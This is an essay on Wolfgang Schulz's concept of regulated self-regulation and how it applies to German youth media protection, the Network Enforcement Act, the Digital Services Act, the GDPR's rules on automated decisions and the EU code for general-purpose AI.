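# Wolfgang Schulz on regulated self-regulation, from broadcasting to platforms and AI

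## What regulated self-regulation means and why Schulz and Held proposed it

Under regulated self-regulation (in German, *regulierte Selbstregulierung*), private bodies write or enforce rules within a framework that the state sets, and the state steps in if they fail. English-speaking lawyers and the institutions of the European Union usually call much the same thing co-regulation. The Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory observed in *Regulated self-regulation from a legal historical perspective* (2015) that the German term was by then familiar in administrative law, political science and sociology.

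British broadcast advertising illustrates such an arrangement. The legal scholar Tony Prosser, in *Self-regulation, Co-regulation and the Audio-Visual Media Services Directive* (2008), describes how the communications regulator, Ofcom, handed control of advertising content to a private body, the Advertising Standards Authority. Broadcasters' licences require them to follow the Authority's directions. A broadcaster that refuses risks a fine from Ofcom and, in the end, the loss of its licence. Ofcom kept control of scheduling, which later allowed it to restrict junk food advertising aimed at children.

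The media lawyer Wolfgang Schulz and Thorsten Held worked this idea out as a set of legal instruments. Both were researchers at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute at the University of Hamburg. The German Federal Commissioner for Culture and the Media commissioned the work. Their interim report, *Regulated Self-Regulation as a Form of Modern Government*, came out in October 2001 and drew mainly on fieldwork in Australia. The German final report, *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens*, followed in May 2002 and covered more countries. An English book with the same title as the interim report appeared in 2004.

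Schulz and Held credit Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a media law scholar who was by then a judge at the German Constitutional Court, with bringing the term "regulated self-regulation" into German legal debate. He thought the state should move from hierarchical control towards modulating processes already under way in society. Schulz and Held added a systematic account of which instruments a legislature has for doing this and how they fit together.

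### Three modes of regulation

Schulz and Held distinguish three modes of regulation. In command-and-control regulation, the state issues commands and prohibitions and checks compliance itself. In pure self-regulation, the state stays out because it assumes that social processes will reach the public goal unaided. Their example is the German press. The third mode combines the two. The state sets a framework for private rule-making and intervenes when private actors miss the goal or produce unwanted side effects.

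Schulz and Held took their definition of the third mode from the Birmingham Audiovisual Conference: self-regulation that "fits in with a legal framework" or has a basis in law. In the 2004 book, the framework serves the state's regulatory objectives. They conceded that the name was awkward but preferred it to "co-regulation", which people used for different things. Some meant a partnership between authorities and industry. The British government, in its white paper on communications, meant any case in which the regulator actively ensures an acceptable solution.

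Private bodies may write and enforce the rules, or they may only enforce rules that the state has written. Germans often call the second arrangement *Selbstkontrolle* (self-monitoring). Schulz and Held include both arrangements in their concept.

They also take a wide view of self-regulation itself. It is explicit when the participants agree on rules, and implicit when an order emerges without anyone deciding on it. It can take place inside one organisation or outside it, between many. That gives a grid of four fields, each with an example from the 2002 report:

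| | Outside the organisation | Inside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Implicit** | The market | Company culture |
| **Explicit** | Codes of conduct | Quality management |

The state can regulate the self-regulation in any of the four, they argue, although industry codes take up most of their attention.

### Why traditional regulation fails

The case for the third mode rests on the weaknesses of the first. From the legal and political science literature Schulz and Held collected seven reasons why command-and-control regulation was losing its force:

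1. It ignores the interests of the firms it addresses, and so breeds resistance where it needs cooperation.
2. The state knows too little about the fields it regulates, and the gap is growing.
3. Information has itself become a means of regulating, and the state has no privileged hold on it, as it has on power.
4. Globalisation lets firms shop around among jurisdictions to escape national rules.
5. No statute can compel initiative, innovation or commitment.
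6. According to systems theory, a school of sociology, the economy, science and other parts of society each run on an internal logic of their own, which politics can hardly steer directly.
7. Traditional regulation intervenes case by case, whereas a complex task calls for influence on a process before its path is fixed.

Schulz and Held explain how self-regulation would help with only the first two of these problems, and the 2001 text covers the rest with "and so on". When firms write the rules, the rules take their interests into account, so they have less reason to resist. Firms also know their own business, so the regulator no longer has to find out everything itself.

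The proposal's answers to most of the remaining problems are fairly easy to infer. The third problem eases along with the second, because those who hold the information now use it to regulate. A firm that helped draft a code may feel some commitment to it, which is relevant to the fifth. Systems theorists themselves answered the sixth with indirect steering. Under the legal sociologist Gunther Teubner's "reflexive law", the state frames its programmes so that each part of society can make sense of them in its own terms. A regulator who takes part while a code is being drafted acts earlier than one who waits for breaches, which addresses the seventh.

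The fourth is awkward because a firm that can move abroad to avoid a statute can also move abroad to avoid a code with a statute behind it. Prosser lists highly international markets among the settings where there may be strong arguments against self-regulation and co-regulation, because it is hard to build a culture of compliance there.

Schulz and Held acknowledge that scholars had studied the failures of traditional regulation far more than the strengths of the alternative. The seven reasons why traditional regulation disappoints do not show that regulated self-regulation works.

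### Two levels and three zones

Regulated self-regulation normally has two levels. Parliament passes a statute that sets the goals and the framework, and a regulator uses its own rules and orders to influence the private process directly. Schulz and Held regard the second level as essential, because circumstances change faster than parliament can legislate and somebody has to keep gathering information and adjusting the instruments. The regulator moderates self-regulation while it works and has to secure the statutory goals by other means if it fails.

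How much the state may hand over is a separate matter, and here constitutional and European law draw the limits. Under the German constitution the answer depends on how strongly a subject touches basic rights. The authors sort subjects into three zones:

- Some matters the state must regulate itself. Broadcasts that violate human dignity, or that are extremely dangerous for children, fall here, because the constitution requires their prohibition.
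- For others, parliament may choose between command and control and regulated self-regulation. The remainder of youth protection belongs to this zone, and German legislators later made use of the choice.
- A third group is closed to the state. Questions of good taste in television programmes are the example, and only voluntary self-regulation can deal with them.

Competition law also constrains self-regulation, because established firms can use a common code to keep newcomers out of the market.

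Regulated self-regulation is meant for the middle zone, and the 2001 report suggests when to use it. The public must not regard the goal as so fundamental that it insists on direct state control. The firms' interests must also overlap at least partly. According to the Australian interviews, self-regulation of the connections between telephone networks had failed because the firms' interests were opposed. It helps if the field changes fast, if the regulator struggles to get information, or if the constitution limits interference, as it does with programme content. On these criteria, Schulz and Held thought that consumer protection and youth protection in broadcasting and online looked promising.

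### Enforced self-regulation

A similar idea had been around for twenty years. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that government compel each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances. An agency would approve the rules or send them back as too lax, and citizens' groups could comment. The company would then pay for its own independent inspectors. If management overruled the inspectors, the compliance director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the company's rules would be punishable by law.

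Braithwaite's first argument, which is missing from the list of seven, was that the state cannot afford enough inspectors. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45 percent of its members, while in 1969 the federal regulator inspected only 5.5 percent of non-members. These figures do not measure how thorough the inspections were or whether dealers behaved any better.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) returned to the proposal in *Responsive Regulation*, where they distinguished enforced self-regulation, a bargain between the state and a single firm, from co-regulation, by which they meant self-regulation by an industry association under some government oversight. One of their examples of co-regulation is an Australian code for supermarket checkouts, negotiated with the retailers' association, under which a customer who finds a wrong price gets the product free.

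Schulz and Held note the same difference, and they deliberately define the term broadly enough to cover both. But the instruments they develop are mostly for collective bodies that write codes for a whole industry. They also borrow from Ayres and Braithwaite the finding that cooperative regulation succeeds more often when the regulator holds heavy sanctions in reserve.

### How wide the concept is

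If the market counts as self-regulation and any legal framework can regulate it, as this definition allows, then an ordinary competition statute is also regulated self-regulation, and it is hard to say what the term excludes. In the 2002 report, Schulz and Held do reserve the word "regulation" for attempts to redirect a social process, which excludes an order to one firm in one case but not the competition statute. Just and Latzer (2004), two researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, define the terms more narrowly in *Self- and Co-Regulation in the Mediamatics Sector*. They do not treat the market as a form of regulation, and they speak of co-regulation only where private rule-making has an explicit legal basis.

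Schulz soon led a project that faced this problem. The European Commission was preparing to revise its television directive and wanted to know what co-regulation existed in the media of the 25 member states, so the project team had to decide what counted. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Study on Co-Regulation Measures in the Media Sector* (2006) warned that a definition covering every attempt to influence the market would erase the line between traditional and new forms of regulation. Its draft of January 2006 has seven criteria for co-regulation, three for the private side and four for the link with the state. The Hans-Bredow-Institut and its partner, the Institute of European Media Law, completed the final version that June.

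| Criterion | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| **Private side** | | |
| 1. Someone creates specific organisations, rules or processes | Codes of conduct, self-regulatory bodies | Informal agreements, case-by-case decisions |
| 2. These influence decisions by persons or organisations | Drafting, implementing or enforcing rules | Pure consultation |
| 3. Those whom the private rules address do this themselves, at least partly | Bodies that the industry founds or funds | Measures by third parties, such as NGOs |
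| **Link with the state** | | |
| 4. The system serves public policy goals targeted at social processes | Rules on minors, advertising or ethics | Measures to meet individual interests |
| 5. A legal connection joins private and state regulation | Acts, regulators' guidelines, contracts | Informal agreements, approval in a minister's speech |
| 6. The state leaves discretionary power to the private system | An act that refers to a code the industry can still change | A one-off adoption of a code, without later changes |
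| 7. The state uses regulatory resources to influence the outcome | Power, or money with a regulatory purpose | Publicity, or money without such a purpose |

The Hans-Bredow-Institut team excluded the Hungarian advertising industry's self-regulatory board, although it could arguably qualify under the 2001 wording, which asks for little more than a fit with a legal framework. The board did not meet the fifth criterion because it had no formal relationship with the state. Hungarian law mentioned the industry's self-regulation, but only to acknowledge that the practice mattered. The board also did not meet the seventh criterion, because the state used neither power nor money to influence the result.

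The criteria narrowed the sample considerably. Correspondents had described about 70 systems that mixed state and private regulation, and the draft describes 19 co-regulatory systems in the EU. A few others met the definition, but the team did not assess them. The team also relaxed one criterion. An earlier version required the private system to have a legal basis, but the researchers changed this to a legal connection to include cases where the state simply attaches itself to an existing industry code.

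So there is a decent answer to the complaint about breadth in the case of co-regulation, but the complaint still applies to the 2002 definition, which the later criteria did not amend.

Prosser objects that pure self-regulation and pure command and control hardly exist, and that real regimes are a "cocktail" of techniques. People call the British press self-regulated, for example, but it works under severe defamation law. (The same doubt applies to the German press, which Schulz and Held treat as a case of pure self-regulation.) He therefore finds restrictive definitions of limited use, and would rather ask whether a regime is open to participation, accountable and independent. This is fair advice on design, since a system could meet all seven criteria and still be secretive or controlled by the industry. But the 2006 team needed a rule for choosing cases, and stated plainly that including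 a system was not a judgment of its effectiveness.

### The missing theory

A legislature cannot tell from any of these definitions which instrument to use for which problem. To decide, it would need what Schulz and Held call a regulatory choice theory, covering both what works and what the law permits. They stated that no such theory existed and that they could not supply one. Instead, they offered a "makeshift" toolbox, which they described in 2002 as open to extension.

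They also openly acknowledged how little they had tested. Comparing levels of protection between countries would require comparing the rules on paper and then checking whether practice follows them. In the 2002 report, they compared the rules for only one example, youth protection. To assess practice, they relied on the judgement of experts and on whatever evaluations the countries had carried out themselves.

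Schulz and Held write as though the theory just hasn't been developed yet. Ayres and Braithwaite are more sceptical. They deny that any strategy is best in general, because a strategy's merits depend on the legal and cultural setting and on how regulators have used it before. Their view still allows for a theory of which instruments suit which conditions, but that theory would have to account for a good deal of local history.

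## From youth protection to online platforms

In 2003 Germany's sixteen states put regulated self-regulation into law to protect minors in broadcasting and online media. Their treaty, the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*, follows what Schulz and Held call the certification model, in which the state recognises a private body and then refrains from acting against firms that follow that body's decisions. Schulz, Held and colleagues (2008), in *Regulation of Broadcasting and Internet Services in Germany*, call this restraint a "protection shield".

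The regulators are the state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasters. The treaty gave them a joint commission for youth protection, the Kommission für Jugendmedienschutz (KJM). It assesses content and recognises the private bodies, while the authorities carry out its decisions. The KJM recognised the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Fernsehen (FSF) for television and the Freiwillige Selbstkontrolle Multimedia-Diensteanbieter (FSM) for online services.

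This loosened the rules considerably for broadcasters. Until then, the authorities decided whether a film could run earlier than its age rating allowed, and only had to consider the private body's opinion.

### One film through the system

Suppose a private channel wants to show an old thriller at eight in the evening. Years ago, the film industry's rating body cleared the film for viewers aged 16 and over, and channels can normally show films with that rating only after ten. The channel thinks the rating is out of date.

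The broadcaster submits the film to the FSF, whose examiners clear it for eight o'clock. After the broadcast a parent complains, and the case reaches the KJM. Even if the KJM disagrees with the FSF, it can overrule the decision only if the FSF exceeded its margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). The concept comes from German administrative law. When a candidate contests an examination result, for example, judges check whether the examiners followed the procedure and ignored irrelevant considerations, but they do not mark the paper again.

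If the FSF stayed within its margin, the authorities cannot punish the channel. If it exceeded that margin, the KJM makes its own assessment and the responsible authority enforces it. The channel also loses its protection if it ignores the FSF, for example by showing the film at eight after the examiners refused to allow it.

### The advice of 2002

Schulz and Held commented on this system while it was still a plan. The federal and state governments had agreed on an outline in March 2002, two months before the final report came out. Schulz and Held thought the treaty had to balance the state's duty to secure the level of protection the constitution demands with the need to give firms enough benefit from self-regulation that they would want to join.

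They mainly proposed reviewing individual decisions separately from the overall performance of the body that made them. In individual cases, the KJM should intervene only if the procedure was faulty, for instance if the examiners gave inadequate reasons, or perhaps if the decision was obviously wrong. To judge the body as a whole, the KJM should re-examine some of its decisions in full, including a random sample, normally without consequences for the channels that had relied on them. The sample could shrink once the body had worked well for years.

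They also worried that if the KJM could only withdraw recognition, it would do so in extreme cases at most, and the threat would lose its force. They therefore recommended graduated sanctions. Under a black sheep rule, a channel that repeatedly defied the private body would lose access to it and need clearance from the KJM, while self-regulation continued for everyone else. Finally, they wanted youth protection groups to take part in drafting procedural rules, in individual decisions or in evaluating the system.

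The law adopted some of this advice. The KJM can review individual decisions only to a limited extent, although the governments' outline had already provided for a margin of judgment. The treaty also requires recognised bodies to include examiners from groups concerned with youth protection. The advice on sanctions seems to have had less effect. In their 2008 overview, Schulz and colleagues mention only revocation as a sanction against a body that breaks the treaty's requirements, and describe no black sheep rule.

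### What the evaluation found

The federal and state governments had agreed from the start to have the reform evaluated, and they gave the job to the Hans-Bredow-Institut. The title page of the institute's *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems* (2007) lists Schulz as project leader and Held as a team member, so two of the concept's authors were assessing its first big application. The team deliberately looked for deficits. It interviewed experts, held a workshop with the institutions involved, visited shops, placed test orders and studied the regulators' statistics.

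According to the Hans-Bredow-Institut summary, the system had become widely accepted after initial difficulties. Before 2003, supervision of online services had been limited to a few individual cases, and the KJM had clearly improved on that. The margin of judgment had caused problems in some cases, but everyone involved thought the concept was becoming clearer.

The most serious criticism concerned the state's supervision of the private bodies, which was the state's safeguard in return for leaving firms alone. The team found that the treaty did not define this supervision in enough detail and that nobody carried it out systematically. The random checks that Schulz and Held had recommended had evidently not become routine.

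The KJM also sometimes hindered self-regulation. Its guidelines were so detailed that they left the private bodies little to write, and some of its press releases pre-empted cases those bodies were handling. Enforcement was slow because the KJM assessed content centrally, while the state authorities still had to hear the firms and impose the penalties. Such delays weaken the arrangement because firms have less reason to join a self-regulatory body if those outside it don't expect prompt punishment.

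Online providers could meet some of their duties by labelling their content for a filter program recognised by the KJM, but by 2007 the KJM had not recognised any, so this part of the system had failed outright. The FSM later took over the job of assessing filters. In a report written after November 2020, the KJM described the FSM's assessments of a filter called JusProg and found the latest one legally unobjectionable, although the filter could not filter content inside apps.

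The team learned more about whether the institutions worked than about whether children saw less harmful material. It concluded that protective measures had some effect in practice, but noted that minors could get round them with recorders and pirated downloads. In a later statement, the Hans-Bredow-Institut compared the system to a balanced "house of cards" and warned that regulated self-regulation delivers its supposed advantages only if many complex conditions are met.

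### The Network Enforcement Act

Platforms raise a problem that the treaty hardly dealt with. A channel that submits a film has chosen it and wants to show it, but a platform carries posts by people it does not know and loses little if a single post disappears.

Schulz and Held (2008), in *Mehr Vertrauen in Inhalte*, nevertheless saw a case for involving private actors online, because there were so many providers and their content crossed borders. The German government at first tried to persuade platforms to handle complaints better. In 2017 it said it was dissatisfied, and parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (*Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, NetzDG) that summer, although most experts at the committee hearing had advised against its approach.

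The Act covered offences already in the criminal code, including incitement and insult. According to a YouTube report under the Act, networks with more than two million registered users in Germany had to remove obviously unlawful content within 24 hours of a complaint. They generally had seven days for less obvious cases. A platform whose complaints system failed systematically risked a fine of up to €50 million.

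A platform could get more time by referring a hard case to a recognised self-regulatory body, whose decision it then had to accept. Critics of the bill had pointed to the youth protection system as an alternative to the whole approach. Schulz (2018) writes in *Regulating Intermediaries to Protect Privacy Online* that the legislators added only this element, and that the industry had not used it by May 2018.

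The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the Act, did not recognise a body until January 2020, when it chose the FSM. The KJM had recognised the FSM since 2005, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted. Independent lawyers sat on the review panel. The FSM counts 230 panel decisions between 2020 and the end of the arrangement in June 2023. By comparison, Facebook alone had reported more than 100,000 content decisions a month on its German service in 2016.

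In 2022 the panel decided 98 cases and found the content unlawful in 35. The route was meant for difficult cases, so the small caseload does not by itself show that it failed. If platforms would otherwise have deleted the doubtful posts to be safe, independent review protected a good deal of lawful speech. But the panel could not review the far larger number of posts that platforms never referred.

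### Schulz's critique of the Act

Schulz's main argument is that a platform with many complaints and a 24-hour deadline has an incentive to save money by deleting whatever looks doubtful. EDRi's *German Social Media law* (2017), a digital rights group's summary of his comments on the draft, adds that the duty to publish takedown figures also encourages deletion, because a platform that deletes on request avoids looking bad in its own report.

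The second step is that context often determines whether speech is unlawful. Child sexual abuse images are unlawful in any setting, but whether an insult or a false accusation is unlawful depends on what the speaker meant and whom they were addressing. German law also treats statements of fact differently from opinions, and courts disagree about which is which. Schulz gives the example of a refugee's selfie with Angela Merkel, which right-wing groups spread with the false claim that the man was a terrorist. A filter that looked for the picture together with the word "terrorist" would also have removed posts criticising the lie.

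Schulz therefore concludes that a statute interferes with the constitutional right to freedom of expression if it makes platforms likely to remove lawful posts, even though a company removes them. The state must then show that the interference is proportionate, and he thought that measures forcing quick judgments or automated moderation would fail this test. He noted that no system in 2018 could detect irony reliably, so his conclusion could change as technology improves. In *Roles and responsibilities of information intermediaries*, Schulz (2019) again made proportionality depend largely on how well platforms can assess context.

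He also objected that the Act probably conflicted with EU law, which leaves supervision of an online service mainly to the country where it is established.

Schulz infers the danger from the Act's incentives, which is reasonable for a law that had applied in full for only a few months. But the paper gives no count of the lawful posts that platforms removed because of the Act, so it does not establish how much lawful speech was lost. Schulz acknowledges that other scholars judged the law more favourably.

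### The Council of Europe and platforms' own rules

Schulz had meanwhile chaired the committee that drafted an alternative, the Council of Europe's recommendation on internet intermediaries, which the organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted in March 2018. Under the recommendation, states should obtain an order from a court or another independent authority before they demand that a platform restrict content, except in urgent cases or when the material is illegal in any context. They should also not design complaint procedures that encourage the removal of lawful posts, "for example due to inappropriately short timeframes". When Schulz uses these passages to criticise the German Act, he is applying standards he helped to write.

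Nearly half of the recommendation addresses the platforms. Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly, but the recommendation follows the UN principles, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. This responsibility matters because platforms do much of the regulating online. Building on the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig, Schulz distinguishes four forces that govern behaviour online: state law, contracts, social norms and computer code. Platforms write the contracts and the code, and to some extent they shape the norms.

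Schulz later turned to this private rule-making. His profile at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*, lists a pilot study of Facebook's "norm-making system" that he published with the lawyer Matthias Kettemann in 2020. In 2023 the two edited a volume on social media councils, outside panels that advise a platform on its rules or review its decisions. Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known example.

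Kettemann and two other co-authors later assessed such boards for the Austrian media regulator. In *The Protection of Freedom of Expression in the Digital Services Act*, a summary from the Leibniz-HBI (the renamed Hans-Bredow-Institut), they call the boards interesting for the medium to long term, provided that they protect expression and diversity of opinion as much as possible.

### The three models in the Digital Services Act

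The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, has largely displaced the German law. The Future of Free Speech (2023) reported that the German government had announced it would repeal the NetzDG for this reason. In 2002 Schulz and Held described three models of regulated self-regulation, built on industry codes, certified self-regulatory bodies and audits, and the DSA contains provisions that closely resemble all three. This comparison is an inference from the Act's provisions and the earlier definitions, and Schulz does not make it in his 2026 article on the Act.

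In the code model, the state registers industry codes that meet legal conditions and can replace all or part of a code that fails. The DSA has a weaker form of this. The European Commission encourages platforms to sign codes of conduct and assesses whether the codes meet their aims. Unlike the regulator in Schulz and Held's version, it cannot replace a failed code with its own. The codes are voluntary, but refusing to join without a good explanation may later count against a platform. In 2025 the Commission brought two existing codes into this framework, one on illegal hate speech and one on disinformation.

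Certified dispute settlement bodies resemble the certification model. A user who disagrees with a platform's decision can take the case to a private body that a national regulator has certified for up to five years. The body must be independent, expert and fair in its procedure. Unlike the FSF's decisions, its decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith, and following them gives the platform no protection from the regulator. The user can start the case, whereas under the NetzDG only the platform could refer a post to the panel.

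The supervision model, in which firms have themselves audited according to the regulator's guidelines, is the closest match to the DSA. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission has set rules for how auditors work. The audit also covers any commitments the platform has made under a code. If the result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. Schulz and Held had considered letting a clean recent audit protect a firm from sanctions, but the DSA offers no such protection.

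The Commission can back all this with fines on very large platforms of up to six percent of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined the platform X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The fine was for misleading "verified" badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data, not for X's decisions about which posts to remove or leave up.

### Who answers for deleted speech

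A government that bans lawful but unwelcome speech has to defend the ban in court. It could avoid this by threatening platforms with fines until they delete posts when in doubt, because the same posts would disappear without a state decision to challenge. In a statement carried by Hiiraan Online (2018), Human Rights Watch warned that the NetzDG turned large platforms into "no accountability" zones, where government pressure escapes judicial scrutiny.

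Schulz himself warns, in a footnote to his 2018 paper, that states or the Commission may persuade companies to "voluntarily" take measures that the law would not let a state impose. The footnote accompanies a passage on the hate speech code that the Commission negotiated with technology companies in 2016. That code was the forerunner of one of the two codes now under the DSA.

Handing hard cases to a recognised body may not solve this. ARTICLE 19 (2017), a free speech organisation, objected that the authority that recognises these bodies under the NetzDG was not insulated from political influence. Schulz similarly noted that the Federal Office of Justice answers to the justice minister, whereas German constitutional law strongly protects the media's independence from the state.

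The reply to the objection comes from the same constitutional tradition. The German Constitutional Court requires legislators to secure a diverse broadcasting system without interfering with journalism, which they do by regulating structures and procedures. On this view, the state may decide who is qualified to judge content and how they must proceed, as long as independent people make the judgment. The youth protection system fits this description fairly well, since the KJM cannot overrule the FSF merely because it would have decided differently. The NetzDG fits it badly because the office depends on a minister and because, as Schulz complained in 2017, the person whose post was at stake had no part in the court proceedings over a fine.

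The DSA gives users more rights. Platforms must give reasons for their decisions and offer an internal complaint procedure as well as access to the dispute bodies. The media lawyer Christian Ollig, whose argument appears in Leibniz-HBI's *When in Doubt, For Freedom of Expression* (2026), considers Article 14(4) most important. It requires platforms to take fundamental rights into account when they enforce their own rules.

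Kettemann and Schulz defend the DSA along these lines in HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), a response to American and European politicians who call it a censorship law. They point out that censorship under German law means state control before publication, and that the DSA contains no such control. Platforms must give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", but these flaggers can only report content, and the platform decides whether to remove it. Kettemann and Schulz accept that platforms remove too much, but see this as a sign of private power.

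This last step is hard to reconcile with Schulz's earlier position. He and Kettemann write that a law creates an incentive to delete when it punishes missed illegal posts more severely than wrongly removed legal ones. In 2018 he called the effect of such a law an interference by the state. A law can interfere without censoring, because interference is a much wider concept. Showing that the DSA is not censorship therefore does not settle whether the state is responsible for the lawful posts that platforms delete under its pressure.

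As a remedy, Kettemann and Schulz propose that national regulators signal that careless deletion can itself count as a systemic risk under the Act. They also concede that supervising risks creates a danger that companies, auditors and authorities will increasingly decide among themselves which speech is too risky.

The reply is weakest for the largest platforms. The DSA requires national regulators to be independent, but the Commission, which oversees these platforms and sets their fines, is a political executive that also proposes EU legislation. Schulz's objection to the Federal Office of Justice also applies to the Commission, at least in part.

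## Algorithms and AI

Schulz brought regulated self-regulation to algorithms through data protection law. In September 2017 he lectured in Hong Kong on *The Role of Codes of Conduct under the GDPR*, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and asked whether co-regulation could "do the trick". A fuller answer came in April 2018, a month before the regulation took effect. *Was bringt die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung für automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme?* (Dreyer and Schulz 2018) examines how far the regulation protects people from software that evaluates them, for instance when they apply for a loan or a job. Schulz wrote the report with Stephan Dreyer, his colleague at the Hans-Bredow-Institut, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned it. The English edition, *The General Data Protection Regulation and Automated Decision-making*, appeared in January 2019.

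### The narrow reach of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits certain automated decisions, but only if three conditions hold together:

1. Software makes the decision without human involvement.
2. It uses personal data to do so.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

If a bank employee signs off on the credit decision the software recommends, the first condition is not met and the ban does not apply. Dreyer and Schulz point out that people often adopt such recommendations without questioning them. Whether the employee has any real influence depends on what they call the architecture of the decision, which includes liability law. An employee who could be held liable for departing from the software's recommendation has good reason to follow it.

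Even when all three conditions hold, the law allows broad exceptions, above all when the person consents. Dreyer and Schulz concluded that the GDPR would prohibit very few systems.

### Why individual rights miss discrimination against groups

People subject to a permitted system have the right to learn roughly how it works and which factors counted in their case, and to ask for a human to decide again. This can correct individual mistakes, especially in unusual cases that the software cannot handle.

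Suppose an employer's software rejects 80 percent of women and 60 percent of men. Each rejected woman can find out which of her data counted against her, perhaps a gap in her CV. She cannot see the two rejection rates, because she would need access to many decisions. The company does not have to disclose its source code or the detailed weights, and has to explain only as much as an average user can understand.

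A related problem is that the same person may fail everywhere if many employers use similar software. The foundation's foreword to the report describes Kyle Behm, an American student with bipolar disorder. Several retailers rejected his applications after an online psychological test, and he learned the reason only because a friend worked at one of them.

In *General Data Protection Regulation Falls Short of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a Hans-Bredow-Institut press release about the report, Schulz called the regulation "blind" to systematic discrimination against entire groups. This is a little stronger than the report's own claim. Data protection authorities may enter a company's premises and inspect its software and databases, and according to the report they can look for discrimination there, since it violates the rights of many individuals at once. But they cannot act against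 harm to society that violates nobody's individual rights. Dreyer and Schulz also doubted that the authorities had enough staff to put much pressure on companies.

### Codes of conduct in the 2018 proposals

The first remedy they list is co-regulation, for which they add the German term *regulierte Selbstregulierung*. Under Articles 40 and 41 of the GDPR, an industry association can write a code of conduct that makes the regulation's vaguer duties concrete. The data protection authority approves the code and accredits a body to monitor it. Authorities also count membership in a firm's favour when they set fines. *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, a study of these provisions, contrasts them with the older EU directive, which left monitoring and enforcement to the authorities alone.

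Dreyer and Schulz give two familiar reasons for using codes: firms know their own systems, and a code can change quickly. They add that a code can pursue aims spread across several statutes and can apply across borders. This cross-border application partly addresses the globalisation problem from the 2002 list, although the authority behind the code still has limited reach abroad.

A code could clarify which combinations of human and automated decision-making fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. It could also go further than the GDPR by committing firms to outside evaluation where their systems put society's interests at risk.

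This second idea has a gap, because authorities can enforce only the GDPR. If an industry's code did not address discrimination against groups, authorities could not use the GDPR to require that it do so. The code would then be close to pure self-regulation for the risks that worried Dreyer and Schulz most. They describe this limit on the authorities' powers but do not apply it to codes.

The proposal takes up about one page of a fifty-page report, and their English summary on the Völkerrechtsblog, *The GDPR and algorithmic decision-making* (2019), leaves it out. Certification plays an even smaller part. The heading refers to "certified" codes, but the text describes approval by the authority, not the GDPR's separate certification scheme. The audits they discuss are inspections by the authority, unlike those in Schulz and Held's supervision model.

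Their other proposals rely on the state or on outsiders:

- Data protection authorities could demand impact assessments for systems that fall outside Article 22, and could warn the public when a few systems come to dominate a field.
- Member states could rule out consent as a basis for automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, at the price of fragmenting EU law.
- Independent experts could examine systems under a duty of secrecy. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would learn little.
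- Evaluators could probe a system from outside with large numbers of test cases, if the law made companies provide an interface for it.
- Consumer and competition law could speed up enforcement, and antitrust and media law could help to keep systems diverse.

They also asked whether data protection law, which exists to protect individuals, is the right place to defend the interests of society at all.

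### Schulz and Hoffmann-Riem on AI

Schulz has continued to work on AI, mostly on other questions. HIIG lists a 2022 guide to explaining automated decisions and a 2025 study of human involvement in consumer lending, both written with several co-authors. It also lists an April 2025 talk at Yale on EU regulation of AI and platforms.

In 2026 he and Moritz Wiechert analysed the first German court rulings on automatically generated content, from search suggestions to language model output. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Freedom of Expression in the Age of AI* (2026), they found that courts apply the traditional law on statements but are changing the grounds of liability. An operator is liable for making the statement possible and increasingly has duties of safety and control. An industry code could spell out what adequate control involves, though this is an inference,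 not their proposal.

Schulz also leads *The Juridification of Communicative Artificial Intelligence*, a project that runs until 2028. According to the DFG, the German research foundation that funds it, the project studies legal concepts such as "personhood" and "opinion" and also covers the EU's AI Act. He does not appear to have applied regulated self-regulation directly to the Act or to general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products.

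Schulz and Held credit Hoffmann-Riem with introducing the term "regulated self-regulation" into German legal debate. His book *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* (2022) has a chapter on self-regulation and regulated self-regulation in the digital world. He distinguishes private rule-making, self-regulation by society, hybrid forms, commitments that firms make to avoid state sanctions, and self-regulation that the state regulates. In the preface, he writes that society cannot rely on state bodies alone to protect rights and interests, that companies must accept duties too, and that civil society needs secure ways to take part. He also thought the EU's legislative proposals at the time, including the draft AI Act, were still insufficient.

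### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The AI Act now provides a test of Schulz and Held's models. The comparisons below are inferences from current law and Schulz and Held's definitions. Schulz does not make them himself.

EU lawmakers added general-purpose models to the Act late in the process. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that this left the duties rather vague, and that formal standard-setting did not suit the short timetable. Lawmakers therefore provided for a code of practice. The code was due by 2 May 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), but the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

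Independent experts wrote the code in a process open to companies and other groups (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025), whereas in Schulz and Held's code model an industry body does the writing. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Acts GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices*, saw conflicting interests and growing political pressure around the drafting. One objection, published in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), was that the code went beyond the Act. By contrast, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati, cited in *Regulating AI Agents*, argued that American firms were weakening it.

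Firms regulate themselves mainly in how they carry out the code. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, each company writes its own framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, and gives the Commission's AI Office access to it. The company also states in the framework how much risk it considers acceptable. This is closer to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation than to an industry code, although Braithwaite wanted an agency to approve the rules first.

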